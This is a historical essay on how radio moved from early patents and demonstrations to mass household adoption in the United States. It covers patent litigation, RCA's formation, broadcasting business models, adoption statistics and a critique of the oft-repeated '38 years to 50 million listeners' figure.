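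Ownership of feedback was especially uncertain. The US government had a claim because it had seized Meissner's patent from the German company Telefunken during the war. Armstrong won in the New York courts, but an appeals court in the District of Columbia gave priority to de Forest. The Patent Office issued de Forest a patent in September 1924 (Morris 1927, *United States v. De Forest Radio Telephone & Telegraph Co*), and the Supreme Court settled the matter in his favor in 1934. A manufacturer in 1920 could therefore pay one claimant and later find that the right belonged to another. Westinghouse allowed for this when it bought a group of patents from Armstrong, paying $335,000 and promising $200,000 more if he defeated de Forest.

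Armstrong later testified that it had been "absolutely impossible" to make a workable radio without practically all the inventions then known. In 1919, a Navy patent investigation found that none of the Navy's suppliers had enough basic patents to build a complete transmitter or receiver without infringing someone else's.

Patent problems had affected the Navy's purchases before the war. Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, writes that in 1910 the Navy made its contractors responsible for any patent claims against their equipment. By 1913 only seven firms were supplying it, and many sold only particular items. One made receivers but did not make transmitters because it lacked the basic patents.

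### The 1916 ruling on the triode

American Marconi sued de Forest's company, claiming that the triode infringed Fleming's patent. De Forest countersued, because Marconi had been using triodes too. Maclaurin says that Marconi first used them at a station in New Orleans, where its other detectors performed so badly that it risked losing a $100,000 contract.

De Forest had an older patent with an effective date of 4 November 1904, twelve days before Fleming's. But in *Marconi Wireless Telegraph Co. of America v. De Forest*, Judge Mayer (1916) found that it described gas heated by a flame and nowhere suggested a glowing filament. He considered the flame detector impractical and noted that it had never been used commercially. He also cited de Forest's December 1905 instruction to his patent lawyer to "look out for Fleming's recent patent".

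In September 1916 the court held that de Forest's triode detector infringed Fleming's patent. The Marconi company had already conceded that it infringed de Forest's patents on the third electrode. Maclaurin and Howeth both conclude that neither company could then lawfully make the triode without the other's consent.

Barnett, a law professor, thinks this overstates the effect of the ruling. He found in the court's docket that the judge suspended the injunction as soon as de Forest posted a bond totaling $5,000 and agreed to report his sales accounts. In January 1917, Marconi tried and failed to have the injunction restored. An appeals court made it permanent that May, but by then the country was at war and the government had taken over private radio.

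Barnett also draws on work by John Howells and Ron Katznelson, who argue that the ruling covered the triode only as a detector. De Forest read it that way and began to advertise his tubes as amplifiers and transmitters. In July 1917, however, the trial court extended the injunction to amplifiers, though not to oscillators. A 1919 decision included oscillators, and a 1922 decision in Delaware limited the patent to detection again. A cautious investor would have had trouble knowing what was legal, even if no court order ever took de Forest's tubes off the market.

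### What the war stopped and what it sped up

The wartime closure silenced de Forest's station and thousands of amateurs. Scott, in *The Technological Development of Radio*, counts 322 licensed amateurs in 1913 and 13,581 by 1917. Amateurs were the most likely listeners for an experimental broadcast, and the government did not let them use even their receivers again until the spring of 1919.

At the same time, armies needed more tubes than amateurs had ever bought. One leading American radio dealer had bought 481 audions from de Forest's manufacturer between 1911 and 1913. In France, Gustave Ferrié, who ran the army's radio service, had acquired an American triode amplifier before the war, but his staff put it in a storehouse and forgot about it. In August 1914 a Frenchman who worked for Telefunken arrived from the United States with several cartons of triodes. Ferrié sent a sample to physicists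 and lamp makers in Lyon. Their first copies broke easily, so they redesigned the tube with a sturdier arrangement of electrodes. French factories made more than 100,000 of the resulting TM tubes during the war and were making 1,000 a day when it ended.

The American government also gave manufacturers a way around the patent deadlock. In 1915 Marconi sought an injunction against Emil Simon, a supplier to the Navy. The lower courts ruled that a patent owner could seek compensation only from the government, so other firms began to build the Navy's designs without worrying about infringement. In March 1918 the Supreme Court reversed this decision, and manufacturers threatened to stop production. Franklin Roosevelt, then acting secretary of the Navy, wrote to de Forest's company accepting some responsibility for patent claims. In July, Congress confirmed that patent owners had to sue the government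 instead of its suppliers. For the rest of the war, a company working for the government could combine everyone's inventions in a single radio.

Howeth puts government spending on radio between July 1910 and January 1920 at $40.4 million. About 90% of the equipment dated from after 1916, and much of it was still in its original crates when officials counted it. AT&T developed radiotelephones for aircraft and submarine chasers. Westinghouse, which had done very little in radio before the war, ended the war with an efficient radio factory and needed another market once military orders stopped. The armed forces had also trained radio operators, and Maclaurin lists former servicemen among the hobbyists of the early 1920s.

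Maclaurin stresses the arrival of the large electrical firms, while Barnett argues that the war affected radio's growth far more than any patent suit did. The war probably delayed regular broadcasting but sped up its spread once it began. Without the closure, de Forest could have gone on broadcasting in 1917, and others might have copied him. But his tubes were uneven in quality and short-lived. Maclaurin gives their average life as about 50 hours, compared with 1,000 for a filament that AT&T had tested in its laboratory by mid-1913. The war gave companies a reason to make good tubes in large numbers. The two effects can't be weighed against each other precisely, but the delay cannot have been much longer than the two and a half years of the closure.

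### How RCA brought the patents together

After the war, the British Marconi company offered to buy 24 alternators from General Electric for $127,000 each, about $3 million in all, and to pay another $1 million. In return, it wanted exclusive rights to use the machine. The US Navy objected because Britain already dominated international cables and radio. In 1914 Britain had cut the cables between Germany and the United States, and naval officers did not want an ally to control the most powerful radio transmitter as well.

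In April 1919 Admiral William Bullard, the Navy's director of communications, asked General Electric not to sell. Some officers wanted the government to sponsor an all-American radio company, but the secretary of the Navy preferred government ownership. According to Radio Broadcast, General Electric then went ahead on its own. Its lawyer, Owen Young, persuaded British Marconi to give up its American subsidiary. In October 1919 General Electric formed the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which took over the subsidiary's assets in November.

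RCA now had access to the alternator and the Fleming patent, but it still needed the triode. In January 1920 the Navy appealed to General Electric and AT&T to reach an agreement. It warned that ships with continuous-wave transmitters could not get the tubes they needed to receive each other's signals, which put lives at risk. On 1 July the two companies signed a cross-license, agreeing to share their present and future radio patents for ten years without royalties. AT&T also bought $2.5 million worth of RCA shares.

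Westinghouse, General Electric's main rival, had been buying patents of its own. In May 1920 it formed an alliance with the successor to Fessenden's company, and in October it bought Armstrong's patents. General Electric had considered making Armstrong an offer, but its lawyer was out of town when Westinghouse's bid arrived. Westinghouse then discovered that RCA had already signed exclusive agreements with the main foreign radio companies, leaving it few partners for an international service. Westinghouse joined the group on 30 June 1921. RCA would sell the group's receivers, buying 60% of its equipment from General Electric and 40% from Westinghouse.

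The group now had rights to more than 2,000 patents. When de Forest later defeated Armstrong in court, Time observed that the ruling would not cripple any of the large companies, because their cross-licenses gave them access to the feedback circuit no matter who had invented it.

Companies outside the group faced restrictions on tubes. Howeth reports that RCA refused to sell tubes to rival suppliers of ship radio until August 1922, and then only on terms that no competitor could survive for long. Before selling out to Westinghouse, Armstrong had licensed 17 small firms (20 according to Radio Broadcast) to make receivers. These firms could sell every part of a receiver except the tubes. RCA sued one of them in 1923, claiming that its sets infringed RCA's patents when customers added tubes bought separately. The Fleming patent had expired by then, and Time's *A Radio Monopoly?* reported that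 several competing companies were selling tubes to the public.

### How much delay the patents caused

Howeth blames the patent policy of the largest manufacturers for slowing radio's development "for over half an important decade". Barnett thinks patent disputes did little harm. He points out that Marconi and de Forest had reached their own arrangement by April 1919, before RCA existed. A lamp manufacturer named Moorhead assembled triodes for de Forest, who passed them to Marconi for sale. Maclaurin says the first order was for 150,000 tubes.

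Neither argument deals very directly with broadcasting. Howeth drew on the files of a customer that wanted cheaper equipment, and many of its complaints concerned ships. Barnett shows that the number of radio stations grew during the lawsuit, but most of these stations handled Morse code, and the law required some ships to carry one.

KDKA in Pittsburgh went on the air almost eight months before Westinghouse joined the patent group. The first radios that a local department store sold to its listeners were crystal sets, which needed no triode. So broadcasting could not have needed the group's final agreement to begin. But Westinghouse had bought Armstrong's patents only four weeks before KDKA opened, and it needed them to sell more sensitive receivers.

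There may also have been fewer essential patents than the lawsuits suggested. After the war, Marconi gave a government board a list of 350 patents it believed the government had infringed. Once Marconi understood how the board was evaluating claims, it cut the list to four. The board considered 209 patents from all the claimants and recommended payments of $2.87 million, about 7% of what the government had spent on the equipment. That cost was noticeable but too small to make radios unaffordable.

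Tubes were still expensive. In January 1920 the Navy estimated that a two-kilowatt tube transmitter cost $1,000 a year to maintain, compared with $100 for an arc transmitter of the same power. It attributed the difference to the price of tubes, which competition might have lowered. Patents therefore seem to have limited who could sell good equipment, and probably raised its price, more than they delayed the first broadcasts.

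### A wireless telephone and an unexpected audience

The companies with the best equipment wanted to use radio for telephone calls. After the Arlington tests, AT&T's chief engineer, John Carty, said that radiotelephones would mainly reach places "where wires cannot be strung" and feed calls into the wire network. This was a sensible plan for a telephone company, but one drawback was that anyone with a receiver could listen to the calls.

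Anyone with a receiver could listen in, which made radio suitable for broadcasting but also made broadcasting hard to sell. In 1898 The Electrician, a British trade journal, had objected that nobody would pay to shout to the world if non-subscribers could listen for free. Two decades later, large firms still had no good answer. David Sarnoff of American Marconi had suggested selling a "radio music box" for the home, but the company did not act on the idea. Even the 1920 agreement between General Electric and AT&T mentioned radiotelephones for the public only as equipment for "amateur purposes".

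Amateurs were already using radio for entertainment. *Inventing American Broadcasting* (Douglas, 1987) cites a newspaper estimate of 122 wireless clubs in the United States in 1912. One Chicago club sent a program in Morse code every evening so members could practice receiving. The program was usually an article about electricity or telegraphy, sometimes with passages in foreign languages to make the exercise harder. In 1914 Hiram Percy Maxim, an inventor in Connecticut, organized amateurs to pass messages across the country, and within four months his league had 200 relay stations.

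Amateurs could also ignore patents when they built their own equipment. Douglas notes that they had simple tuners before 1910, while the Navy and a leading commercial company still used sets that could barely separate stations. By then the Navy and commercial firms operated only 15 to 20% of all stations.

Naval officers regarded the amateurs as a nuisance, sometimes with good reason. Some amateurs sent ships on imaginary rescue missions. In January 1910 the steamer Bremen asked the Nantucket lightship for its position and the weather. The lightship had sunk a week earlier, and an amateur replied in its place with false answers to both questions. After 1912 the law required licenses for transmitting stations and confined most amateurs to short waves, which experts thought were nearly useless. But anyone could still listen, and a boy who had built a receiver to follow Morse code could also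 hear a voice if someone transmitted one.

### The first regular programs

Charles Herrold, who ran a radio school in San Jose, California, was broadcasting music every week by 1912. He played phonograph records over an arc transmitter, and his listeners included local amateurs. Regular broadcasting was therefore possible before anyone had made a good transmitting tube. But Herrold's programs remained a local curiosity until the government closed his station in 1917. He did not receive a license for its successor, KQW, until December 1921.

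De Forest had much more publicity. In 1916 he put a triode transmitter in the New York building of the Columbia phonograph company and played its records daily. That November he broadcast the presidential election results from his station in the Bronx, four years before KDKA did the same. He told his listeners that Charles Evans Hughes had won, although Woodrow Wilson had been reelected. De Forest had ambitious plans for his technology, whose legal status was in dispute, but the war closed his station within six months.

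Hanso Idzerda, a Dutch engineer, began broadcasting a series of advertised concerts from The Hague in November 1919. The Detroit News bought a transmitter from de Forest's company and started broadcasting in August 1920. So KDKA's claim to be first depends on a narrow definition that requires a government license, a published schedule, and an intention to serve the general public.

KDKA grew out of the hobby of Frank Conrad, a Westinghouse engineer. He built a station on the upper floor of his garage in 1916, and after the war he began transmitting phonograph records. Amateurs liked them enough that he announced a two-hour program every Wednesday and Saturday night. Joseph Horne, a Pittsburgh department store, then advertised crystal sets for $10 and up and sold out within a few weeks.

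Harry Davis, a Westinghouse vice president, saw that there were customers for a much simpler product than the international message service the company had been trying to build. He decided to make Conrad's broadcasts regular and sell receivers that anyone could use. The experiment was cheap for Westinghouse because it already had engineers, a factory, and an audience of amateurs within range.

### Three ways to pay for a broadcast

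Each of the early American broadcasters had something else to sell. Herrold had a school, de Forest sold tubes, Columbia sold records, and Westinghouse sold receivers. None of them had to charge listeners, so they avoided the problem that The Electrician had raised.

Profits from selling receivers could pay for a station while few people owned a receiver. Suppose a station costs $50,000 a year and its owner makes $10 on each receiver. The station pays for itself only if it produces at least 5,000 extra sales every year. People who already have a receiver keep listening without paying any more. They may have bought it from a competitor, who then benefits from the programs without helping to produce them. The method therefore works best at the beginning, and for a company with a large share of sales.

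Many other organizations ran stations for publicity or as a public service. Scott estimates that in 1922 radio-related firms owned about a quarter of American stations, and that other businesses, such as newspapers and hotels, owned another quarter. Schools, churches, clubs, and public bodies owned 40%. Few stations sold advertising. Station owners treated broadcasting as an expense, so they had little reason to pay performers, and a station could close whenever its owner lost interest.

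In 1922 AT&T opened a New York station, WEAF, and offered to let anyone speak to the public for a fee, much as it charged for long-distance telephone calls. On 28 August a real-estate company paid for a ten-minute talk promoting apartments in Queens. Because the speaker paid for the broadcast, the station did not need to collect money from listeners, which it had no way to do.

AT&T also used its patents to protect this business. It claimed that its agreement with General Electric gave it exclusive rights to make radiotelephone transmitters, and in 1923 it began pressing other stations to buy licenses. It charged $4 per watt of transmitter power, with a minimum of $500 and a maximum of $3,000. Maclaurin writes that station owners objected less to the fee than to a condition that barred them from selling airtime. They feared that AT&T would end up with a monopoly on broadcasting, as it had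 in telephones. AT&T brought a test case against one unlicensed station and settled it in 1924. By 1930, according to Scott, nine out of ten stations sold advertising.

Britain chose to charge listeners. In October 1922 a group of manufacturers formed the British Broadcasting Company, which began daily programs in November and carried no paid advertising. Anyone with a receiver had to buy a license from the Post Office for 10 shillings a year. The Post Office passed half of this to the company, so 100,000 licenses would bring the company £25,000 a year. The company also received a royalty on its members' sets. Listeners paid the license fees and the government collected them, so Britain does not quite fit Scott's description of European broadcasting as financed by governments.

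The license fee had an advantage over set sales because people paid it every year, even if they had bought their receivers long before. It also gave the broadcaster an income that did not depend on pleasing advertisers. However, the fee was hard to enforce because the Post Office could make it illegal to listen without paying but had no technical way to cut anyone off. Many people built their own sets and never bought a license.

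## How fast households bought radios, and how long the lag was

American listeners never had to pay a license fee. To listen, a family that owned a receiver paid only for batteries or electricity, so the main obstacle was getting the receiver.

Stations appeared much faster than listeners did. The Census Bureau series shows 30 stations on 1 January 1922 and 556 on 1 March 1923, and the number stayed between 528 and 681 for the rest of the decade. The number of homes with a radio grew about thirty-fold between 1923 and the 1930 census, so nearly all the audience arrived after the number of stations had leveled off.

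*Retail Radio Sales in the United States, 1922-1949* (Caldwell, 1950) compiles estimates of what the radio trade sold each year. The average price of a set is the retail value of the sets divided by the number sold.

| Year | Stations | Sets sold | Average price | Homes with radio (Census Bureau) | Homes with radio (Caldwell) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 30 | 100,000 | $50 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
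| 1923 | 556 | 550,000 | $27 | 400,000 | 1.0 million |
| 1924 | 530 | 1.50 million | $67 | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| 1925 | 571 | 2.00 million | $83 | 2.75 million | 3.5 million |
| 1926 | 528 | 1.75 million | $114 | 4.5 million | 5.0 million |
| 1927 | 681 | 1.35 million | $124 | 6.75 million | 6.5 million |
| 1928 | 677 | 3.28 million | $122 | 8.0 million | 7.5 million |
| 1929 | 606 | 4.43 million | $136 | 10.25 million | 9.0 million |
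| 1930 | 618 | 3.83 million | $78 | 13.75 million (census in April: 12.05 million) | 12.05 million |
| 1931 | 612 | 3.42 million | $66 | 16.7 million | 14.0 million |
| 1932 | 604 | 3.00 million | $47 | 18.45 million | 16.8 million |

### Which count of homes to believe

The best single figure comes from the census of April 1930. Education by Radio, a bulletin on educational broadcasting, reported that 12,078,345 of 29,980,146 families, or 40.3%, had a radio. Caldwell's figure is about 30,000 lower, perhaps because of a later correction, but the difference is too small to matter. The trade magazine Broadcasting reported that census takers ignored second sets and radios in cars and offices, so the figure counts families with a radio, not the number of sets. The government announced the national total on 30 November 1931, when the count was twenty months old and more than half of families probably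 had a radio.

The figures for other years are estimates, and some can't be right. Caldwell gives 400,000 sets in use in 1922, including home-built ones, but only 60,000 homes with a radio. That would be an average of six or seven sets per home, which is implausible. The 60,000 may refer to the beginning of the year, or it may leave out home-built sets. Either way, the audience at the end of 1922 was probably several times larger than the usual figure implies.

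The Census Bureau's estimate for mid-1930 looks too high, at 1.7 million above the census count from three months earlier. Radio Retailing, another trade magazine, estimated that 2.25 million homes bought their first set in the last nine months of that year. At that rate, about 12.8 million homes would have had a radio by the end of June. In September, the Press (1930), a New Zealand newspaper, reported a survey that also put the number at 12.8 million.

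The same sales estimates suggest that radio reached mass adoption, or half of all families (slightly more than 15 million), in about April 1931. Adding 2.25 million homes to the census count gives 14.3 million at the end of 1930, and another 250,000 homes a month bought a first set in 1931. A straight line between the Census Bureau's estimates for mid-1930 and mid-1931 gives December 1930 instead. Caldwell's figures give mid-1932 if they are for the end of each year, which he doesn't specify.

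A third series is further off, with figures for 1930 and 1940 that are evidently too low. *Selected Communications Media*, a table in the government's *Statistical Abstract* for 2003, takes its figures from the Radio Advertising Bureau, a trade association. It puts the share of households with a radio at 39% at the end of 1930, which is lower than the census found that April, even though about two million homes bought a first set in between. It gives 73% for 1940, whereas APM Reports (2014) gives 83%.

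The two series agree in later years, but this is weak evidence that they are correct, because they probably share a source. Caldwell lists 26,666,500 homes with a radio for 1937, and the Census Bureau lists the same number, rounded, for 1938. Several other figures from the 1930s also match with a one-year shift.

### What people were buying

The average price of a radio rose from $50 in 1922 to $136 in 1929, so cheaper radios don't explain the growth of the 1920s. Buyers paid more because they were getting a different product.

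In 1922 many people built their own radios. Caldwell puts radio sales that year at $60 million, of which only $5 million was for finished sets and $6 million for tubes. The other $49 million went on batteries, parts and accessories. A hobbyist could wind the coil of a crystal set at home and buy the detector and earphones. The set needed no battery, but it worked only fairly close to a station, and only one person could listen on each pair of earphones. Cheap crystal sets probably explain why the average price of a set fell to $27 in 1923.

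The average price of a tube, calculated from Caldwell's totals, fell from $6.00 in 1922 to $2.67 in 1923 and $1.10 in 1932. The first drop came as the Fleming patent expired and competitors entered the market, but sales also rose from 1 million tubes to 4.5 million that year, which would have lowered costs with or without the patent. A receiver with several tubes could pick up distant stations and power a loudspeaker, so a whole family could listen together.

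Most early loudspeakers were horns attached to something like an earphone, and they sounded thin. In 1925 Chester Rice and Edward Kellogg, two engineers at General Electric, described a loudspeaker in which a coil moves a paper cone, a design still in use. It reproduced low notes much better than the horns did.

Powering a radio was also a nuisance. A typical tube set of the early 1920s needed a heavy rechargeable battery for the filaments and a bank of dry batteries for the plates. Sets that ran from a wall socket became common after about 1927. Radio had started as a hobby for people who could solder, but by 1929 finished sets, which anyone could switch on, accounted for 71% of the money spent on radio, up from 8% in 1922.

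Sales fell from 2 million sets in 1925 to 1.35 million in 1927, then more than doubled in a year. Buyers may have been waiting for the plug-in sets. They may also have been put off by the noise, because stations were free to interfere with each other until the Radio Act of 1927 set up a commission to regulate them. We can't tell from Caldwell's totals how much either mattered.

Falling prices mattered more after 1929. The average price of a set fell by about two-thirds, from $136 that year to $47 in 1932, while consumer prices overall fell by about a fifth. The industry's revenue from sets fell by more than three-quarters, from $600 million to $140 million. But the industry still sold 3 million sets in 1932, at the depth of the Depression, and by either series at least seven million more homes had a radio that year than in 1929.

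*Selected Communications Media* reports that the share of households with telephone service, by contrast, fell from 41.6% in 1929 to 31.3% in 1933. A family that lost its income could save the monthly bill by giving up its telephone, but giving up a radio it had already paid for saved almost nothing. Advertisers paid for the programs, which made radio unusually well suited to a population that was becoming poorer.

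### Farms and the South

In 1930, 40.3% of families nationally had a radio, but the share was 63.3% in New Jersey and 5.4% in Mississippi. The Museum of Broadcast Communications reports that half of urban families owned a radio, compared with only 21% of farm families.

The usual explanation, that farms had no electricity, is partly right. Only about one American farm in ten had mains power in 1930, which must have kept many farmers from buying the new plug-in sets. But twice as many farms had a radio, so the radio owners without mains power must have used batteries, their own generators, or crystal sets.

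Iowa is a counterexample. The Iowa State Planning Board's *Farms with radios* (1930) reports that 50.8% of the state's farm families had a radio, slightly above the 48.6% that the census found for all Iowa families. In Georgia, 9.9% of families had one, and in Alabama 9.5%. Iowa's farmers were generally richer than tenant farmers in the South, and income probably explains much of the difference.

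Farmers had not been especially late at the beginning either. Surveys by county agents, the government's local advisers to farmers, found 145,000 radios on farms in 1923 and 553,000 in 1925, according to a summary by the University of Illinois Library. Those figures are more than a third of the Census Bureau's total for all homes in 1923 and a fifth of its total for 1925. The two sources may have counted differently, but town families seem to have overtaken farmers as radio became easier to use. Farmers paid an average of $175 for factory-made sets in 1923, more than six times Caldwell's average for the country, presumably because cheap crystal sets were useless far from stations.

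The gap in radio ownership narrowed slowly. *1938 U.S. Radio Census* (2018), a post on the hobby site OneTubeRadio, reproduces figures from the May 1938 issue of Broadcasting. By then, 82% of American families had a radio. The share was 95% in California, Nevada, Oregon and Washington, but 42% in Mississippi. In Minnesota, 93% of urban households and 77% of rural households had a radio.

### Fitting a curve to the record

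People who study how products spread often use a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. It rises slowly at first because there are few owners for others to copy, fastest when half of the population has the product, and slowly again as the number of people without it runs down. If p is the share of households that own a radio, the curve follows from

logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)] = a + rt

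Here t is time in years, r is the speed of adoption, and a sets the starting level. The logit turns the S-curve into a straight line, so two points determine it.

About 10% of families had a radio in mid-1925, based on the Census Bureau's figure of 2.75 million homes with radios and assuming that the number of families grew steadily between the 1920 and 1930 censuses. By the 1930 census, four years and nine months later, the share had risen to 40.3%.

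logit(0.10) = ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.20

logit(0.403) = ln(0.403/0.597) = −0.39

r = (−0.39 + 2.20)/4.75 = 0.38 per year

Between 10% and 90%, the logit rises from −2.20 to +2.20, a difference of 4.39 when calculated from the unrounded values. At r = 0.38 per year, this takes 4.39/0.38, or about 11.6 years. The curve reaches 50%, where the logit is zero, 5.8 years after mid-1925, in the spring of 1931. It reaches 90% early in 1937.

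| Date | Share on the curve | Share in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1922 | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| Mid-1924 | 7% | 5% |
| Mid-1928 | 26% | 28% |
| Early 1938 | 93% | 82% |
| 1940 | 97% | 83% |

The curve is accurate near the middle. As far as anyone can tell, someone who fitted it in 1930 would have correctly dated the point when half of households had a radio. For 1922 it gives a share about fifteen times the recorded one, although the record for that year is poor. The Radio Advertising Bureau's figures do not reach 90% until 1949. If those figures still ran low, the true date was somewhat earlier, but going from 10% to 90% of households clearly took closer to twenty years than twelve.

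The Second World War explains some of the extra time, because the government halted production of household radios from April 1942 to October 1945. But adoption had fallen behind the curve well before 1942. A plain logistic curve assumes that everybody will eventually buy the product and that the whole country adopts it at one rate, and neither was true of radio.

Mississippi shows why national growth slowed in the 1930s. The share of its families with a radio rose from 5.4% in 1930 to 42% in 1938, a growth rate (r) of about 0.32 per year. That is not much slower than the national rate of 0.38 in the late 1920s, and faster than the national rate of about 0.24 over the same eight years. Mississippi's families were buying radios at a fairly normal pace, but they had reached the 5% mark about six years later than the country as a whole. When curves with different starting dates are added together,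 the total climbs more slowly at the end than any one of them.

The result depends as much on the choice of points as on the formula. Using 40.3% for 1930 and 83% for 1940 gives an r of 0.20 and a time from 10% to 90% of 22 years, almost twice the first answer. A forecaster with only the early figures could not have known this. Fitting the curve also requires two reliable shares, which did not exist for radio until broadcasting was several years old.

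### The lag for each pair of dates

The time from invention to mass use depends much more on where the count starts than on these disputes about the data. The table uses four starting points from radio's early history and two end points, and takes April 1931 as the date when half of households had a radio.

| Start | To KDKA's broadcast, November 1920 | To half of households, about April 1931 |
|---|---|---|
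| Fessenden sends speech by spark, late 1900 | 20 years | 30½ years |
| Fessenden applies for his patent, May 1901 | 19½ years | 30 years |
| Brant Rock demonstration, December 1906 | 14 years | 24½ years |
| Armstrong's drawing of the feedback circuit, January 1913 | 8 years | 18 years |

The lag ranges from about 8 years to about 31. Moving the date of mass adoption to December 1930 or the middle of 1932 would change the figures in the last column by about a year at most. Counting from 1913 instead of 1901 shortens the lag by almost twelve years.

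Each starting point suits a different purpose. The 1901 date suits someone who reads a patent and wants to know when the invention will reach ordinary homes. The 1906 date suits someone who has watched a working demonstration. The 1913 date comes closest to measuring how long radio took once its main components existed, but nobody could have chosen it at the time, because only hindsight shows which component was the last important one. In 1913 Armstrong had only a notarized drawing, and the triode did not yet have a high vacuum.

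Of the thirty years after the patent application, it took 5½ to reach Brant Rock, 6 more to reach the feedback circuit, almost 8 more to reach KDKA, and another 10½ to reach half of households. No single stage accounts for most of the delay. The last was the longest, when the technology worked and people could buy it in shops. But about two-thirds of the total had passed before there was a regular broadcast for most people to hear.

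### Did radio take 38 years to reach 50 million listeners?

A much more famous figure for radio's lag is 38 years. *The Emerging Digital Economy*, an April 1998 US Department of Commerce report by Margherio, Henry and colleagues, states that "Radio was in existence 38 years before 50 million people tuned in", and gives 13 years for television and four for the internet. The radio figure still circulates. MediaVillage's *1998 E-Commerce Report*, a trade-press article, repeats it beside the growth of ChatGPT.

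The 1930 census is enough to refute the claim about radio. The average family had 4.1 members, so the 12.08 million families with radios contained about 50 million people. *Broadcasting* published this calculation in 1931. Not all of those people listened. John Karol, director of market research at CBS, counted only three listeners per set to exclude infants and dependent elderly people, and still arrived at 52 million by late 1931. His starting figure of 17.3 million sets was about half a million more than the sum of its components, but correcting it would only reduce the audience to about 50 million. Radio therefore reached 50 million potential listeners between nine and a half and eleven years after KDKA's election broadcast. Even counting from Fessenden's first transmission of speech by spark, it took at most 31 years.

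Gisle Hannemyr, a Norwegian internet researcher, traced the claim in *The Internet as Hyperbole*. In January 2001 he looked for examples with search engines and asked colleagues, a newsgroup and a mailing list for more. Together they found several hundred. Most cited no source. The rest usually credited a person, and they named more than a dozen different people, including Bill Gates. The place also varied, and one financial newsletter applied the same 38, 13 and four years to Asia.

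The earliest version Hannemyr found was a graph in a report on internet retailing that the investment bank Morgan Stanley published in May 1997. It showed radio growing in nearly a straight line from its start in 1922 to about 50 million users in 1960, which is where the 38 years come from. Hannemyr pointed out that 50 million was only 28% of the American population in 1960, when nearly everyone had a radio at home. He wrote to the graph's makers but got no answer, and he couldn't explain such a large error.

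The likely explanation is that Morgan Stanley plotted households and called them users. In the Census Bureau's series, the number of households with a radio first passed 50 million in 1960, when it reached 50.2 million. The series has 45.75 million households with television that year, and Hannemyr read about 45 million television users off the graph. Television passed 50 million households in 1963, and the graph started television in 1950, which gives the 13 years. Hannemyr estimated that the households with radios in 1960 contained 149 million people, almost three times the number of households.

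The Commerce Department's report also compared different populations. Its endnotes say that the radio and television data are for the United States, but the 50 million internet users were worldwide. The report counted the internet from 1993, when the Mosaic browser made the web easy to use, which left out the years when the internet was mainly for academics. It did not leave out the years when radio was mainly for hobbyists.

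After that the numbers spread quickly. A report for the European Commission copied the passage without credit in October 1998. The Observer, a British newspaper, changed the figures to about 37 years for radio, 15 for television and just over three for the web. A book by Scandinavian academics then cited the Observer and added that the listeners were "world-wide". A Norwegian member of parliament used the comparison to argue for policies friendlier to technology, and an adviser included it in a memorandum to the British House of Commons.

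### Hannemyr's alternative and what it leaves out

Hannemyr recalculated the figures by multiplying the number of American households with each technology by average household size. He started each count when he judged that people had settled on what the technology was for and were unlikely to go back. He chose 1920 for radio, because KDKA established it as a broadcasting medium. He chose 1945 for television, when the wartime halt to its development ended, and 1989 for the internet, when companies began selling access to the public.

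| Years after the start | Radio (1920) | Television (1945) | Internet (1989) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 million |
| 5 | 17 million | 16 million | 6.1 million |
| 10 | 56 million | 80 million | 79 million |

By this measure, all three passed 50 million users in less than ten years. The internet looks even slower as a share of the population, because the country had more than twice as many people in 1999 as in 1930. Its 79 million users were less than a third of Americans, while radio's 56 million were almost half.

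His figures for radio are probably somewhat high. At 4.1 people per home, 56 million users means 13.7 million homes, which matches the Census Bureau's doubtful estimate for mid-1930. The census count from April gives just under 50 million users. For 1925, 17 million users means about 4 million homes, compared with 2.75 million in the Census Bureau's series and 3.5 million in Caldwell's. With these corrections, radio would have reached 50 million users only months later, so his main conclusion still holds.

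The choice of 1920 is more open to argument. Hannemyr acknowledged that there was no single right date, and that one could date radio's invention to 1894, when the British physicist Oliver Lodge demonstrated a wireless telegraph. But 1920 is a sensible choice for comparing how fast the public took up radio and the internet. It is also fairly consistent with his 1989 start date for the internet, because each date leaves out about twenty years, counting from Fessenden's patent application for radio and from 1969 for the internet, when its predecessor, the ARPAnet, began operating.

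For someone trying to forecast radio in 1901, however, the years before 1920 mattered. An investor who had read Fessenden's application and somehow knew Hannemyr's result, that a new medium reaches 50 million Americans within ten years of its start, might have expected a mass audience by 1911. But Hannemyr counts from 1920, and the audience did not reach 50 million until about 1930.

An observer at the time would have struggled to tell when the move to mass use had begun. Fessenden's company was advertising radiotelephones in 1904, and de Forest was playing records to New York every day in 1916. Either could have looked like the beginning. KDKA's first broadcast did not look very different from de Forest's, and 14 months later the whole country still had only 30 stations. By March 1923, when 556 stations were on the air, an observer could have been fairly confident that broadcasting would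 last. Half of American households had a radio about eight years after that.

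## Early predictions about radio and how they turned out

By March 1923, it was easy to predict that broadcasting would last. Nathan Stubblefield, a farmer and self-taught inventor near Murray, Kentucky, had already described it at the end of 1901, when Fessenden's patent was still an application. The New York Sun's *Here's Wireless Telephone* (1901) reported his claim that one central station could send weather bulletins and presidential election news into every home. KDKA did broadcast presidential election results when it opened almost nineteen years later.

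Stubblefield's prediction came true, but not through his invention, which did not use radio waves and never carried a voice much farther than a mile. A forecast can be right about what people will do with a technology and wrong about how or when it will work, so these parts need separate scores.

### Stubblefield's demonstrations

On 1 January 1902 Stubblefield put his transmitter in Murray's courthouse square and ran two wires from it into the ground. He set up five listening stations around the town, the farthest six blocks away. According to the St. Louis Post-Dispatch (1902), his 14-year-old son Bernard talked, whispered, whistled and played the harmonica, and people at every station heard him at the same time. The newspaper reported a crowd of a thousand. In *Nathan Stubblefield*, Mishkind (2021) reports seven stations and hundreds of witnesses.

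Nine days later Stubblefield showed the system to a reporter from the paper. In a cornfield 500 yards from the house, the reporter heard the boy whisper the numbers from one to ten as clearly as if the two of them were in the same small room. The two men then walked into the woods with four steel rods, joined in pairs by about 30 feet of wire with an earphone in the middle. The reporter chose where to push the rods into the ground and heard the voice just as clearly. He gave the distance as about a mile, a figure he got from Stubblefield.

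Stubblefield predicted that voice messages would reach the whole country, then Europe, ships at sea and moving trains. "The world is its limits," he said. But he claimed only that it was already practical to send one message, such as weather news from Washington, from a central station to many receivers. Each receiver would consist of an earphone, a few feet of wire and a gong to call the listener. Like the telephone companies after him, he saw it as a defect that anyone with a receiver could listen. He admitted that he could not make a conversation private, and hoped that someone would find a way to tune each transmitter to a single receiver.

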